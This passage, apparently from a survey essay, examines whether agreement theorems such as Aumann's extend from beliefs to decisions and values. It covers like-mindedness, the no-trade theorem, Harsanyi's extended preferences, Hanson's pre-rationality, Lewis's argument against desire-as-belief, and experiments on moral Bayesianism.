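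Hellman also shows that, for most ways of dividing up two people's information, tiny changes to their beliefs can leave them without a common prior. But tiny changes don't lead to large disagreements. If Ruth's prior is P and Karl's is Q, the averaging proof gives r = P(A | C) and k = Q(A | C), so their disagreement is exactly the difference between the two priors' probabilities of A given their common knowledge. Hellman proves a general version of this, which gives Aumann's theorem when the difference is zero. Lehrer and Samet mention a similar result that limits how far apart people's probabilities can be when they have only something close to common knowledge.

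## Agreement about decisions requires like-minded agents

Ruth and Karl could come to agree about the effects of a higher minimum wage, as in Aumann's theorem, but they might still vote differently. The closest result to an agreement theorem for preferences concerns decisions. Cave (1983), in *Learning to Agree*, and Bacharach (1985), in *Some extensions of a claim of Aumann in an axiomatic model of knowledge*, independently proved that, under two conditions, two people can't have common knowledge that they have made different decisions. Both people must obey the sure-thing principle, a rule about decisions under uncertainty, and they must be *like-minded*, meaning that they would make the same decision given the same information.

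### Two detectives in a locker room

Aumann illustrated the theorem with a story he attributed to Bacharach, which Bonanno and Nehring (1997) quote in *Agreeing to Disagree: A Survey*. A police chief puts two detectives, Alice and Bob, on a murder case and tells them to work separately. They went to the same police school, so the same clues would lead them to the same conclusion, but they will probably find different clues. The night before each has to decide whom to arrest, they meet in the locker room and tell each other whom they plan to arrest, but don't discuss their clues. If both plans are common knowledge by the time they leave, they must be planning to arrest the same person.

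What Alice and Bob learned at school is a decision rule D, which gives an action D(E) for any information E. As with the nine balls, E is the set of states that a person hasn't ruled out. The *sure-thing principle* applies to events E₁, E₂ and so on that don't overlap:

if D(E₁) = D(E₂) = … = a, then D(E₁ or E₂ or …) = a

The name "sure-thing principle" comes from Savage, whose example Samet (2022) discusses in *The impossibility of agreeing to disagree*. A businessman would buy a property if he knew that the Democrats would win the next election, and would also buy it if he knew that the Republicans would. He should therefore buy it without waiting for the result. Similarly, if Alice would arrest the butler whatever the blood type of a stain, she needn't send the stain to the laboratory.

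The proof follows Aumann's but uses the sure-thing principle instead of averaging. Let C again be the smallest event that is common knowledge between the two people. If it is common knowledge that Alice will take action a, then D assigns a to each of her cells inside C, so D(C) = a. If it is also common knowledge that Bob will take action b, then D(C) = b by the same argument, so a = b.

Aumann's theorem is the special case in which the decision is to announce a probability for some event. The announcements obey the sure-thing principle because of the averaging argument, and a common prior makes the two people like-minded.

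### What like-minded people already share

To apply the theorem to Ruth and Karl, we need to know what their decision rules look like. Geanakoplos (2021), in *Game Theory Without Partitions, and Applications to Speculation and Consensus*, builds an optimal decision from a set of available actions, a utility function, a prior and the person's information. For someone who maximises expected utility,

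D(E) = the action a with the highest value of Σ P(s) u(a, s), over all states s in E

Anyone who decides like this obeys the sure-thing principle, whatever they want. The sum for a large event is just the total of the sums for its parts, so an action that comes out best in every part also comes out best overall. (If two actions tie, we can treat the whole set of best actions as the decision.)

Like-mindedness depends on what people want. Suppose E contains a single state, so that Ruth and Karl know every relevant fact. Their probabilities no longer matter, and each picks the action with the highest utility in that state. If they are like-minded, they must pick the same one. So like-minded people must already agree about what to do in every situation where the facts are known. Ruth and Ivan are not like-minded, because he would oppose a higher minimum wage even if he knew that it would eliminate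 few jobs.

Passing the test isn't enough to make people like-minded, either. Ruth and Mina would vote the same way if they knew how many jobs a rise would eliminate, but they disagreed when they had only their shared prior, because Mina was less willing to risk unemployment.

People with different priors can be like-minded if their utilities compensate for the difference. If Ruth thinks few and many losses are equally likely and values them at +10 and −10, she will always make the same choice as someone who gives them probabilities of 25 and 75 per cent and values them at +20 and −6⅔, because probability times utility comes to +5 and −5 for both people. Apart from such coincidences, two people who maximise expected utility are like-minded if they have the same prior and their utilities lead them to the same choice among the available actions whatever they learn. Their utilities can differ,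 and Alice and Bob can disagree about anything that has no bearing on the arrest. But where the arrest is concerned, the theorem assumes the agreement in values that we were hoping to derive.

Without like-mindedness, the other assumptions don't guarantee agreement. Suppose there is only one possible state, in which the butler did it, and both detectives know this. Alice assigns a utility of +1 to arresting him, while Bob assigns −1 because he thinks the victim deserved it. Both assign 0 to letting the butler go. They have the same information and the same prior, which gives the only state a probability of 1. Both obey the sure-thing principle, since a single state can't be divided into smaller events. Alice decides to arrest the butler, Bob decides not to, and both decisions are common knowledge, so they meet every condition except like-mindedness.

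Alice and Bob can disagree about whether to arrest the butler even if both want murderers arrested. Suppose they have pooled their clues and are both 80 per cent sure that he is guilty. Compared with letting him go, both assign +1 to arresting him if he is guilty. If he is innocent, Alice assigns −1 to arresting him and Bob assigns −9. The arrest is then worth 0.8 − 0.2 = +0.6 to Alice and 0.8 − 1.8 = −1 to Bob. Alice therefore favours the arrest and Bob opposes it, and explaining their reasoning to each other would not reveal a mistake by either of them.

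The theorem is still useful for diagnosing disagreements. Suppose that Ruth and Karl both maximise expected utility and have a common prior, and that it is common knowledge that they will vote in opposite ways. By the first half of the proof, neither would change their vote if they knew only what is common knowledge between them. Their beliefs would then be identical, so only their utilities could explain the different votes. Private information therefore can't sustain a disagreement like this once it is common knowledge.

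### Do the two conditions make sense?

In 1990, Yoram Moses and Gal Nachum argued that Bacharach's conditions require people to make decisions in situations that can't arise. Bonanno and Nehring retell their example, in which Columbo and Maigret are investigating a murder with three suspects, A, B and C. Both follow the same rule:

- If you know who did it, indict that person.
- If you have ruled out exactly one suspect, arrest whichever of the other two comes first in the alphabet.
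- If you haven't ruled out anyone, don't arrest anyone.

Columbo has ruled out C, so he plans to arrest A. Maigret has no clues, so he plans to arrest nobody. Maigret can tell from Columbo's plan that Columbo has ruled out either B or C, but not which, so he still can't rule anyone out. Their different plans become common knowledge even though both detectives follow the same rule.

The rule seems to obey the sure-thing principle as long as the states describe only who did it. "A or B" and "A or C" both lead to the arrest of A, but these events overlap, so the principle doesn't apply to them. But to represent what the detectives know about each other, the states must also include which suspect Columbo has ruled out. The cell in which he has ruled out C and the cell in which he has ruled out B don't overlap. He arrests A in both, so by the sure-thing principle he should also arrest A when he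 knows only that he is in one cell or the other. Under the rule he arrests nobody in that case, so the rule violates the principle and isn't a counterexample to the theorem.

Moses and Nachum object that Columbo could never be in that position. He would have to know that he had ruled out either B or C without knowing which, but in these models people always know what they know and what they don't. Combining two states of knowledge in this way, they write, "does not result in a state of knowledge at all". Tarbush (2013), in *Agreeing on decisions*, describes a similar problem with like-mindedness. In the nine-ball example, Karl's decision rule would have to cover what he would do if he knew only that the ball was 1, 2 or 3, a position Ruth can be in but Karl never can.

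Samet (2010), in *Agreeing to disagree: The non-probabilistic case*, avoids these impossible situations by comparing two people in the same state. Suppose Alice has all of Bob's evidence and keeps investigating after he goes home each day, so Bob knows that she knows at least as much as he does. If he also knows whom she plans to arrest, he should plan to arrest the same person, because he would have reached her conclusion with her evidence. Samet calls this the *interpersonal sure-thing principle*.

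That isn't enough when Alice and Bob each know something the other doesn't, so Samet adds a third detective from the same school, called Dummy. He assumes that for any added detective who never knows more than the others, we can find decisions that still obey the principle. Suppose Dummy knows only what is common knowledge between Alice and Bob. If their plans are common knowledge, he knows both plans and that both detectives are at least as well informed as he is. He must therefore copy both Alice and Bob, so their plans must be the same.

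Bob has no reason to adopt Alice's decision if she has better evidence but different aims. Samet proves that the interpersonal principle implies like-mindedness, meaning that two people who know the same things must make the same decision. If Bob and Alice know the same things, Bob knows that Alice is at least as well informed as he is. Alice knows her own decision, so Bob knows it too, and the principle requires him to adopt it. If Bob minded a wrongful arrest nine times as much as Alice does, he would violate the principle once they had pooled their clues.

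Tarbush instead adds the missing situations to the model. For each combination of a person's cells, he adds imaginary states in which that person knows only that the truth lies in one of those cells, while everyone else knows as much as before and doesn't notice the change. The sure-thing principle then covers what Columbo would do if he secretly knew less. In these imaginary states people don't always know what they don't know, and Tarbush leaves open whether another construction could avoid this. He keeps like-mindedness, but applies it only to information that both people could have, in reality or in the imaginary states. In the nine-ball example, the only such information is that the ball is one of the nine. So like-mindedness requires only that Ruth and Karl would make the same decision if that were all they knew, which is what the proof needs. People with opposite aims could easily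 fail to meet this weaker requirement.

Aumann and Hart's repair, in *Agreeing on Decisions*, also assumes "like-minded decision makers". The latest repair, by Samet, shows why like-mindedness is so hard to do without. Suppose Alice would make the same decision with any of several bodies of knowledge, so that only what they have in common matters to her choice. Suppose the same is true of Bob, and that what his bodies of knowledge have in common is the same as what hers do. Samet's condition is that Alice and Bob must then make the same decision, and he proves that it holds if and only if they can't openly disagree. Any assumptions that rule out open disagreement must therefore imply this condition. Samet considers it essential to assume that the two people have the same interests, as two doctors might when they both want what is best for a patient. Even Savage's businessman must have the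 same preferences before and after the election.

### Trade between people with different tastes

Economists have a related theorem that applies even when people have different utilities. Suppose a concert ticket is worth $30 to Ruth and $50 to Karl if the concert goes ahead, and nothing to either of them if it doesn't. They both think there is a 90 per cent chance it will. Ruth has the ticket, which is worth $27 to her on average and $45 to Karl, so she sells it to him for $36. Each expects to gain $9, and this can be common knowledge.

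Karl later hears a rumour about the singer's health and offers to sell the ticket back for $25. Ruth has heard nothing, but she can work out that he would gain only if he now thought the chance of a concert was below 50 per cent. At those odds the ticket is worth less than $15 to her, so she refuses. She would refuse a lower price too, because whatever Karl asks, his willingness to sell shows that the ticket is worth less than 60 per cent of that price to her.

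Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, proved a general version of this. They begin with risk-averse people who have already made every trade that benefits someone without harming anyone else. Each person then receives some private information. If it is common knowledge that a further trade is possible and that everyone expects to be no worse off from it, nobody expects to gain from it. If everyone is strictly risk-averse, they won't trade. The economist Milton Harris called this the Groucho Marx theorem, after Marx's remark that he would never join a club that would have him as a member.

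The argument again uses averaging. Suppose an event C were common knowledge and a trade looked good to everyone in each of their cells inside C. They could then have agreed beforehand to make that trade whenever C happened. On average, this agreement would have made someone better off and nobody worse off, so they can't have already made every worthwhile trade.

The theorem doesn't require a common prior. Ruth and Karl can start with different opinions about whether the singer is ill, as long as they agree on how likely the rumour would be in either case. They also don't need similar utility functions. The theorem rules out trades that people make only because they have different information, but not the first sale, which made both of them better off because Karl likes the singer more than Ruth does.

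When Karl tried to sell the ticket back, Ruth learned something about the concert, because they were both estimating the chance of the same event. When he first offered her $36, she learned that he would enjoy the concert more than she would, which gave her no reason to expect to enjoy it more herself. They can both know this indefinitely without either being mistaken. If they had valued the ticket equally, she would have had no reason to sell it to him.

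## Whether everyone shares a common starting point for values

If people share a common prior, their different probabilities have a single starting point. If their values had one too, we might be able to derive like-mindedness instead of assuming it. Economists routinely assume a common prior for beliefs but almost never assume anything similar for values. Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asks why economists accepted that utilities are personal but not that probabilities are, when Savage's theory derives both separately for each person.

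Aumann had asked this in almost the same words in 1987, and he answered that tastes are inherently personal. It would be silly to call someone's tastes biased, but we often criticise people for wishful thinking, which means letting their preferences influence their judgement. We can sensibly ask an expert how likely something is, but not what our tastes should be.

This is a good answer for a liking for beer, but it is less convincing for Ivan's objection to governments setting wages. He probably thinks Ruth is making a mistake, and people do ask friends, priests and philosophers for advice about what matters.

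People's choices don't always show where their beliefs end and their values begin. A different prior can make up for different utilities, as the economist Robin Hanson (2018) points out in *Rationality Requires Common Priors*. Mina, for example, shares Ruth's prior of 70 per cent but assigns −40 to large losses instead of −10. She would vote in exactly the same way if she had Ruth's utilities and thought the chance of small losses was 37 per cent, because

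(0.7 × 10) / (0.3 × 40) ≈ (0.37 × 10) / (0.63 × 10)

This would stay true after any number of studies, since each study multiplies both ratios by the same factor. An economist could therefore give Ruth and Mina a common utility function just by describing Mina as a pessimist. This doesn't work for Ivan, because no probability can turn Ruth's +10 for a rise with few losses into his −5. Hanson replies that calling an event unlikely is different from calling it unimportant, so we can't freely swap the two. To show that people share a common starting point for values, we need an argument about what they want.

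### Harsanyi's argument from the causes of preferences

Harsanyi, who argued for common priors, also made an argument of this kind about preferences. It concerns *extended preferences*, which compare being one person in one situation with being another person in another. In an example from Greaves and Lederman's *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being* (2016), Makena prefers meat and Laurence prefers fish. Makena might also prefer being Makena, with Makena's tastes, and eating meat to being Laurence, with Laurence's tastes, and eating fish. Greaves and Lederman think she can have this preference even though she can't become Laurence, just as a sick person can prefer to be well while knowing that they won't recover.

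Harsanyi wanted to compare how well off different people are. Many economists believed that a person is better off when they get more of what they prefer. But Makena's ordinary preferences rank only her own possible situations, and Laurence's rank only his, so we can't use them to determine which of the two is better off. Extended preferences compare different people's lives, so if everyone had the same ones, we could use those instead.

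A single ranking would then lie behind everyone's ordinary preferences, much as a common prior lies behind everyone's beliefs. Makena's preference for meat would be the part of the ranking that applies to someone with her characteristics, just as her posterior is the common prior conditioned on her information. Broome (1993), in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, reconstructs Harsanyi's argument for such a ranking roughly as follows:

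1. Everyone's preferences have causes, such as their genes, upbringing and circumstances. Call the full list of causes φ.
2. Anyone with the same φ would have the same preferences. So a single function U(x; φ), which psychologists could in principle discover, represents everyone's preferences over outcomes x.
3. We can describe outcomes fully enough to include everything in φ. Instead of "eating fish", we can consider "eating fish, with the genes and upbringing that made Laurence like it".
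4. The causes of people's differences are now part of what they are comparing, so everyone must rank these fuller outcomes in the same way.

Broome rejects the last step. He would rather be an academic with an academic's values than a financial adviser with a financial adviser's values, because an academic has some chance of making a worthwhile contribution to knowledge. He knows he would value knowledge less if he were an adviser, but he compares the two lives using the values he has. He expects an adviser would have the opposite preference. Adding the causes of each outlook to the description changes the lives that Broome and the adviser are comparing, but it doesn't change the causes that shaped the two of them.

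Broome uses a simpler case to show how the mathematics can mislead. Suppose that people care more about comfort, c, and less about excitement, e, as they get older. At age t, their preferences are

U(c, e; t) = (t/100) log c + (1 − t/100) log e

U contains no information about whether people want to be older. With 60 units of comfort and 40 of excitement, it is about 3.8 at age 30 and 3.9 at age 60 (using natural logarithms). If we divide U by t/100, the order reverses, with about 12.7 at age 30 and 6.6 at age 60. Yet nobody's preferences between comfort and excitement have changed, because at any given age the division only changes the units. Harsanyi's function has the same limitation. It represents the preferences of people with each set of causes, but not how anyone would compare lives shaped by different sets.

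We can always construct a common extended ranking that fits everyone's ordinary preferences. For example, we could list all of Makena's possible lives in her order of preference and then put all of Laurence's below them in his. A common prior is much harder to find, because Ruth's and Karl's beliefs are about the same states, so some combinations of beliefs fail the betting test. Accepting the same extended ranking would not change people's tastes, so Makena would still order meat and Laurence would still order fish.

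Broome finds a different argument mixed in with Harsanyi's. If Ruth had all of Laurence's characteristics, nothing of her own personality would be left. That life would therefore be exactly as good for her, or for anyone else living it, as it is for Laurence. If people always prefer what would be better for them, they must all have the same preferences between such lives.

Broome accepts this argument except for the assumption that people prefer what would be better for them. Ruth's preference can't make Laurence's life better than Makena's, so it would have to follow some independent fact about which life is better. Broome doubts that such a fact always exists. He thinks some lives are objectively better than others, but that people can weigh knowledge against wealth differently without being irrational, ill-informed or wrong.

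### Impartial observers who disagree

Harsanyi also used extended preferences to argue for a form of utilitarianism. He imagined an impartial observer who ranks societies as if they had an equal chance of being each person in them, with that person's tastes as well as their income. If there are n people, the value of a society x is the average

w(x) = [u₁(x) + u₂(x) + … + uₙ(x)] / n

where u₁(x) is how good it is to be the first person in that society, and so on. If everyone has the same extended preferences, everyone who takes this impartial view will reach the same moral ranking. People's moral preferences would then converge even though their tastes didn't.

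*The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics* (Mongin, 2001) shows that Harsanyi needs to assume that all observers average the same set of utilities, but that he doesn't justify this assumption. Without it, each observer has their own set. For example, Ruth and Karl might agree that a wage rise would help a worker and hurt a shop owner, but disagree about how much each life would change.

| Observer | Worker's life (no rise / rise) | Owner's life (no rise / rise) | Average (no rise / rise) |
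|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 0 / 6 | 10 / 6 | 5 / 6 |
| Karl | 0 / 3 | 10 / 5 | 5 / 4 |

Ruth and Karl are both impartial, and both respect the worker's and the owner's preferences about their own lives, yet Ruth supports the rise and Karl opposes it. Mongin calls his version of the result the "Many Impartial Observers" theorem. He also questions whether observers must give themselves an equal chance of being each person, and works out a version in which each observer has their own probabilities. Ruth and Karl could then also disagree because they assign different probabilities to being the worker or the owner.

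Harsanyi thought that people's extended preferences would differ only as long as psychology was too primitive to explain them. Mongin replies that even perfect psychological knowledge would only let everyone make the same predictions. He adapts a fable by La Fontaine about a rich, worried banker and a poor, cheerful shoemaker. The two could understand each other's lives completely and still each prefer the other's life.

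When Harsanyi defended uniformity in detail, he wrote about amounts of utility instead of preferences. Mongin accepts that everyone might calculate these amounts in the same way, and so agree that the shoemaker's life satisfies the shoemaker more than the banker's life satisfies the banker. But it doesn't follow that anyone prefers to be the shoemaker. Mongin thinks a case for uniform comparisons is more promising if it starts from the claim that well-being is objective. People would then agree about who is better off, not about what anyone wants.

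In *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons* (2014), the legal scholar Matthew Adler keeps extended preferences but lets them differ between people. Harsanyi's observer uses empathy, imagining what it would be like to be someone else. Adler argues that this is sometimes impossible, because people have characteristics that the observer couldn't acquire without becoming a different person. He relies instead on sympathy, meaning concern for how the other person's life goes. Comparisons of well-being then come from many sympathetic spectators, who may disagree.

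In *Aggregating extended preferences*, Greaves and Lederman (2016) raise two objections to Adler's approach. The first is that when his spectators compare different people's lives, they are judging who is better off, which is a belief and not a preference. The second is that a rule he has proposed for combining the spectators' rankings makes a vast number of lives incomparable. Under this rule, one life is at least as good as another if and only if every spectator ranks it at least as high. If even one spectator would rather be a Roman slave than Queen Victoria, we can't conclude that Victoria was better off.

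Other ways of combining people's extended preferences have problems too. Suppose Ruth and Karl would each rather live in the city than in the country. But everyone, including Ruth and Karl, would rather be Ruth in the country than Karl in the city, and would rather be Karl in the country than Ruth in the city. If we respect people's preferences about their own lives as well as the preferences that everyone shares, we have to rank the lives in a circle:

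Ruth in the city > Ruth in the country > Karl in the city > Karl in the country > Ruth in the city

We could rule this out by requiring everyone to rank Karl's possible lives as Karl does. But Greaves and Lederman argue that people can be rational and well informed, in the usual sense, without having to share his ranking. They conclude that people who base well-being on preferences should look for another way to compare lives.

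### Where a prior comes from

Hanson also looks for a common starting point by asking what caused people's differences, but he asks this about beliefs. If you learned that someone had used a brain probe to randomly change your prior a few minutes ago, you would probably want to change it back. So whether it is reasonable to keep a prior seems to depend partly on its origin.

Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, turns this idea into a formal condition. In standard models, everyone knows everyone's prior for certain, which leaves no room to ask how likely a person was to end up with a different one. Hanson therefore imagines an earlier version of each person, called a *pre-agent*, who doesn't yet know which priors nature will assign. The pre-agent's probabilities are a *pre-prior*, q. Hanson calls a person *pre-rational* if, for any event A and any assignment of priors,

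q(A | the assignment) = p(A)

where p is the prior that the assignment gives to that person. In other words, people should believe what they would have believed if they had started with no prior of their own and then learned which priors everyone had received.

Suppose that Ruth has a brother called Leo. Each of them had an equal and independent chance of inheriting a gene for optimism from their mother or a gene for pessimism from their father. Before seeing any evidence, optimists think there is a 70 per cent chance that a wage rise will cost few jobs, and pessimists think there is a 30 per cent chance. Ruth inherited optimism and Leo inherited pessimism. For Ruth to be pre-rational, her pre-prior must satisfy

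q(few losses | Ruth optimistic, Leo pessimistic) = 0.7

q(few losses | Ruth pessimistic, Leo optimistic) = 0.3

But if Ruth accepts the ordinary account of genetics, she knows that the gene she inherited did not depend on the labour market. The two probabilities should then be equal, and they aren't. To keep her prior, Ruth would have to believe that she had a 70 per cent chance of inheriting optimism if wage rises eliminate few jobs, but only a 30 per cent chance if they eliminate many. She would also have to believe that Leo's gene provides no further information about job losses. To keep his prior, Leo would have to believe that his own gene was the informative one.

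So Ruth and Leo can have different priors only if they disagree about where their priors came from. If they agree that they inherited their genes by chance, neither should let their gene affect their beliefs. Hanson says the same about two astronomers who have seen the same data but disagree about whether the universe is finite. Each would have to believe that nature was more likely to give them a prior that favours a finite universe if the universe was finite.

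People learn about genetics from experience, which a pre-agent wouldn't have, so Hanson adds the same background information B to both sides of the condition. He doesn't assume that everyone has the same pre-prior, but his argument does require people to accept that they could have received each other's priors. If Ruth were certain that she could never have been a pessimist, the second equation wouldn't apply to her.

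In *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*, the AI researcher Abram Demski shares Hanson's intuition but doubts that the formal condition captures it. He discusses Wei Dai's example of a programmer who tosses a coin to decide whether a robot will believe that coins land heads two-thirds of the time or one-third of the time. To be pre-rational, the robot would have to treat the programmer's toss as evidence about other coins, which it isn't. Demski agrees with Hanson that something is wrong with the robot's beliefs. But the robot isn't breaking any law of probability, and Hanson's condition doesn't tell it how to find a better prior.

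A designer could plan for some of these problems. Demski imagines a robot whose beliefs are sometimes altered by cosmic rays. Its designer could give it a prior that leads it to repair its beliefs when it finds evidence of damage. The robot with the coin-toss prior has no such way to repair its beliefs. No real agent has a pre-prior, so Demski questions why a condition on pre-priors should persuade anyone to change their mind.

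Hanson replied that he was only proposing one more condition on rationality, and that a complete method for becoming rational would be too much to expect. Demski partly accepts this, since the mathematician John Nash didn't have to explain how players would reach an equilibrium when he first defined one. But Demski thinks it would count against the idea if nobody could ever explain how to become pre-rational.

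### Whether the argument applies to values

Dai also asked why Hanson's argument should apply only to priors. People's genes and upbringing give them their utility functions as well. Suppose that another gene makes Leo dread unemployment as much as Mina does, so that he assigns −40 to large job losses and Ruth assigns −10. By analogy with Hanson's condition, Ruth and Leo should each have the utilities that a pre-agent would have after learning who had inherited which gene. If v is the pre-agent's utility function and u is the one that a person receives, then for every outcome o

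v(o | the assignment) = u(o)

Learning something doesn't change a utility function, so the left side is v(o). Every utility function Ruth could have received must therefore be the same as v, including Leo's. Dai found this conclusion absurd and thought it counted against pre-rationality unless there was a reason to apply the idea only to priors.

Hanson agreed that people should consider what the origins of their preferences can tell them, but he didn't see why this would give everyone the same preferences. He argued that beliefs are about the world, so they shouldn't change if only the person changes, whereas values are about the person, so it seems reasonable for them to differ between people. Dai answered that, under expected utility theory, it is also irrational for a person's values to change over time, because the person would then fail to carry out their own plans. Hanson replied that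 two people can have different preferences without being irrational, and so can one person at two different times.

Whichever of them is right about a single person, the point about plans doesn't apply to Ruth and Leo, who aren't carrying out one plan. But their different beliefs can cost them money in a way that different tastes don't. Leo would sell for $40 a promise to pay $100 if few jobs are lost, because he thinks the promise is worth only $30. A dealer could buy it from him and sell it to Ruth for $60, since she thinks it is worth $70. The dealer makes $20 whatever happens to the jobs, and Ruth and Leo together lose $20. By contrast, when Ruth sold Karl a concert ticket because he liked the singer more, they were both better off. The risk of such a loss gives Ruth and Leo a reason to agree on probabilities, at least if they share their money, but no reason to agree on tastes.

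Dai suggested that a person's present and future selves could both do better by committing to a compromise between their preferences. The same can be true of two people. If Ruth and Ivan planned to give $100 each to opposing campaigns, and the donations would cancel out, they might both prefer to give the money to a hospital instead. But this bargain doesn't require shared values, and its terms depend on the values they already have.

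Hanson's claim that values are about the person works well for tastes. If Leo had inherited a liking for wine instead of beer, he would have had a good reason to drink wine. But Ivan, who objects to the minimum wage, thinks it would be wrong for governments to set wages even if he had been brought up to approve of it. He judges that world by his present values, just as Broome does when he imagines life as a financial adviser.

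Ivan's conviction isn't clearly like Ruth's optimism either. When a pre-agent learns that Ruth inherited optimism, it can ask whether she was more likely to inherit it if wage rises cost few jobs. She wasn't, so the pre-agent's probability that wage rises cost few jobs doesn't change, and Ruth can see that her optimism is just noise. To do the same with Leo's dread of unemployment, the pre-agent would have to ask whether he was more likely to inherit it if unemployment really was that bad. That question makes sense only if there is a fact about how bad unemployment is, beyond how much people mind it. Demski notices the same difference between beliefs and values. If two people find that their beliefs differ only because of genetic chance, it seems reasonable for them to do something like average their beliefs, but it doesn't seem equally reasonable to average their values.

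We could avoid Dai's conclusion by including people's tastes in the outcomes, so that the pre-agent ranks beer for a beer drinker above beer for a wine drinker. Ruth and Leo could then have different tastes and still share the pre-agent's utility function. But that function would be a common extended preference, like Harsanyi's, and we would need to explain where it came from. Broome compares lives using values that came from his own history. A pre-agent without genes or an upbringing has no such history, so we would have to choose its values ourselves.

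### What a common starting point would require

Harsanyi's argument works only if there is a reason why people with different histories should rank whole lives the same way. Understanding what caused each other's preferences isn't enough, as the example of the banker and the shoemaker shows. But if there were facts about which lives are better, and being rational and well informed meant knowing those facts and preferring accordingly, people's extended preferences would have to agree.

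Hanson's argument could apply to values only if there were similar facts about them. Suppose Ivan discovered that his upbringing would have made him object to the minimum wage whether or not the objection was correct. If there is a fact about whether it is correct, he would have the same reason to doubt his objection as Ruth has to doubt her optimism, and he would need other evidence to decide what to believe. If there is no such fact, learning where his objection came from gives him no reason to give it up.

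## Treating value judgements as beliefs

If there are facts about what is good, Ivan's objection to the minimum wage may be a belief about one of them, and evidence could correct it. This suggests the most direct route from the Blackwell–Dubins theorem to a theorem about values. It has three premises:

1. Judgements about value are beliefs, which people hold with more or less confidence.
2. Evidence bears on these beliefs.
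3. People agree closely enough about how it bears on them.

If all three hold, people who keep receiving the same evidence should come to agree about what is good. Whether they would also come to want the same things depends on how desires are related to beliefs.

### Confidence in a moral claim

Someone can be equally certain that murder is wrong and that deceiving a friend to get ahead is wrong, and still think that murder is much worse. Michael Smith calls a person's confidence in such a judgement its *certitude*, and how wrong they judge the act to be its *importance*. *Moral Bayesianism* is the view that certitude works like any other degree of belief and obeys the laws of probability.

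Nissan-Rozen (2017), in *Reasoning with comparative moral judgements*, defends this view with three claims about runaway trolleys. The first is that it is permissible to divert a trolley away from five people onto a track where it will kill one. The second is that it is impermissible to save the five by pushing a man off a bridge into its path. The third is that there is no morally significant difference between the two cases. The claims can't all be true, but after years of reading and discussion Nissan-Rozen still finds each of them plausible. A Bayesian can make sense of this, because someone who is sure that exactly one claim is false, but has no idea which, can give each claim a probability of 2/3 and the combination of all three a probability of zero.

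### Lewis's argument against desire as belief

The philosopher David Lewis formulated a simple link between believing and wanting in 1988, in order to refute it. According to the *desire-as-belief thesis*, a rational person wants something exactly as much as they believe it would be good. Write A for "the minimum wage goes up" and G for "it would be good for the minimum wage to go up". If we measure desires on a scale from 0 to 1, the thesis is that

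desire for A = P(G)

Hájek and Pettit (2004) explain in *Desire Beyond Belief* that this must hold for every rational person and continue to hold as they learn.

Lewis published a shorter refutation in 1996, which Bradley and List (2009) restate in *Desire-as-belief revisited*. It needs one more assumption, called *invariance*: learning that A is true doesn't change how much a person wants A. The idea is that when Ruth asks herself how much she wants a wage rise, she is already imagining that it happens, so the news that it has happened should make no difference. But if the thesis is true, her desire after the news is P(G | A), while her desire beforehand was P(G). Invariance therefore requires that

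P(G | A) = P(G)

so that whether the rise happens is never evidence about whether it would be good.

Ruth may meet this requirement at first but violate it after learning something new. Suppose she thinks A and G are independent and each 50 per cent likely, so that each of the four combinations has a probability of 1/4. A friend whom she trusts completely then tells her that A and G aren't both true. The three remaining combinations now have a probability of 1/3 each, so P(G) is 1/3 but P(G | A) is 0. By the thesis, she should want the rise to degree 1/3 now and to degree 0 once it happens, which violates invariance. Since nearly anyone could learn something like this, Lewis concluded that the thesis leads to a contradiction in all but trivial cases. In *David Hume, David Lewis, and Decision Theory*, Byrne and Hájek proved a stronger version, but also argued that a defender might escape the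 refutation by adopting a form of causal decision theory or by replying that it covers only impossibly ideal agents.

Bradley and List think invariance is the faulty assumption. After the friend's remark, a wage rise would be bad news, so Ruth ought to want it less when she hears about it. They also describe a case in which the thesis and invariance are both true. They treat each possible world as a pair of a factual state and an evaluative state, and suppose that a person's probability for the pair is the product of the probabilities for the two states. They apply the thesis to purely factual claims whose goodness is a purely evaluative question. They think the thesis is most defensible for complete descriptions of the facts, such as one that specifies exactly how many jobs a wage rise costs and what other effects it has.

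Under this rescue, a person's utility for a completely described outcome would be their confidence that the outcome is good, which is what a merging theorem for values requires. But because the factual and evaluative parts are independent, factual evidence could never change that confidence, so it could not make people's values merge.

Hájek and Pettit propose that "good" is *indexical*, so that its meaning depends partly on the speaker's state of mind, much as the meaning of "here" depends on where the speaker is. G then becomes a different proposition as Ruth's beliefs and desires change, and Lewis's proof fails because it treats G as fixed. Lewis had seen this possibility and thought it too easy a victory. Hájek and Pettit reply that several established theories of ethics make goodness or rightness indexical in this way. But the proposal is a problem for merging, because Ruth and Ivan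 no longer share a question. If they mean different things by "good", they could both be certain and right and still want opposite policies.

The thesis also recognises only two grades of value, good and not good. Suppose someone thinks that eating meat has a moral value of 10 if it is permissible and −100 if it isn't, and considers the two equally likely. Its expected value is 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 100 = −45. Broome (1991) argues in *Desire, belief and expectation* that desires should match expected goodness of this kind, and shows that this is consistent with decision theory. Nissan-Rozen proved in *A triviality result for the "Desire by Necessity" thesis* that Broome's version can't be combined with three other reasonable conditions except in trivial cases. Stefánsson and Bradley (2016) found in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance* that Lewis's invariance condition conflicts with the standard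 version of the decision theory he was using. They conclude that desires can match expected goodness as long as the contents of claims about value are not fixed.

None of this refutes the premise that value judgements are beliefs, because Lewis attacked only the link to desire. Ruth might believe that giving half her salary to low-paid workers would be good without wanting to do it. *Internalists* about moral motivation think that judging something right necessarily motivates people to some extent, while *externalists* think that it usually does but needn't. If the externalists are right, everyone could agree about what is good and still have different utility functions.

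### Experiments on moral confidence

Whether people's moral confidence behaves like a probability is partly an empirical question. Cohen, Nissan-Rozen and Maril (2024), in *Empirical Evidence for Moral Bayesianism*, tested this using a simple property of probabilities: if exactly one of two things will happen, a person's probabilities for them must add up to 100 per cent. Desires don't have to add up this way, since someone who will get either tea or coffee may strongly want each.

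The researchers gave people dilemmas with two possible outcomes, such as whether their country will admit refugees from Africa or send them back. Each person marked a position on a sliding scale for only one of the outcomes. The researchers then added the average answers for the two outcomes and measured how far the total was from 100. In the first study, with 389 participants and 76 everyday dilemmas, the totals were closer to 100 for beliefs than for desires, however important the dilemma was. In the second study, with 355 participants, the researchers added moral dilemmas and asked how appropriate each action would be. The totals were, on average, 7.0 points from 100 for beliefs, 10.8 for moral judgements and 16.6 for desires. Moral judgements differed significantly from desires but not from beliefs.

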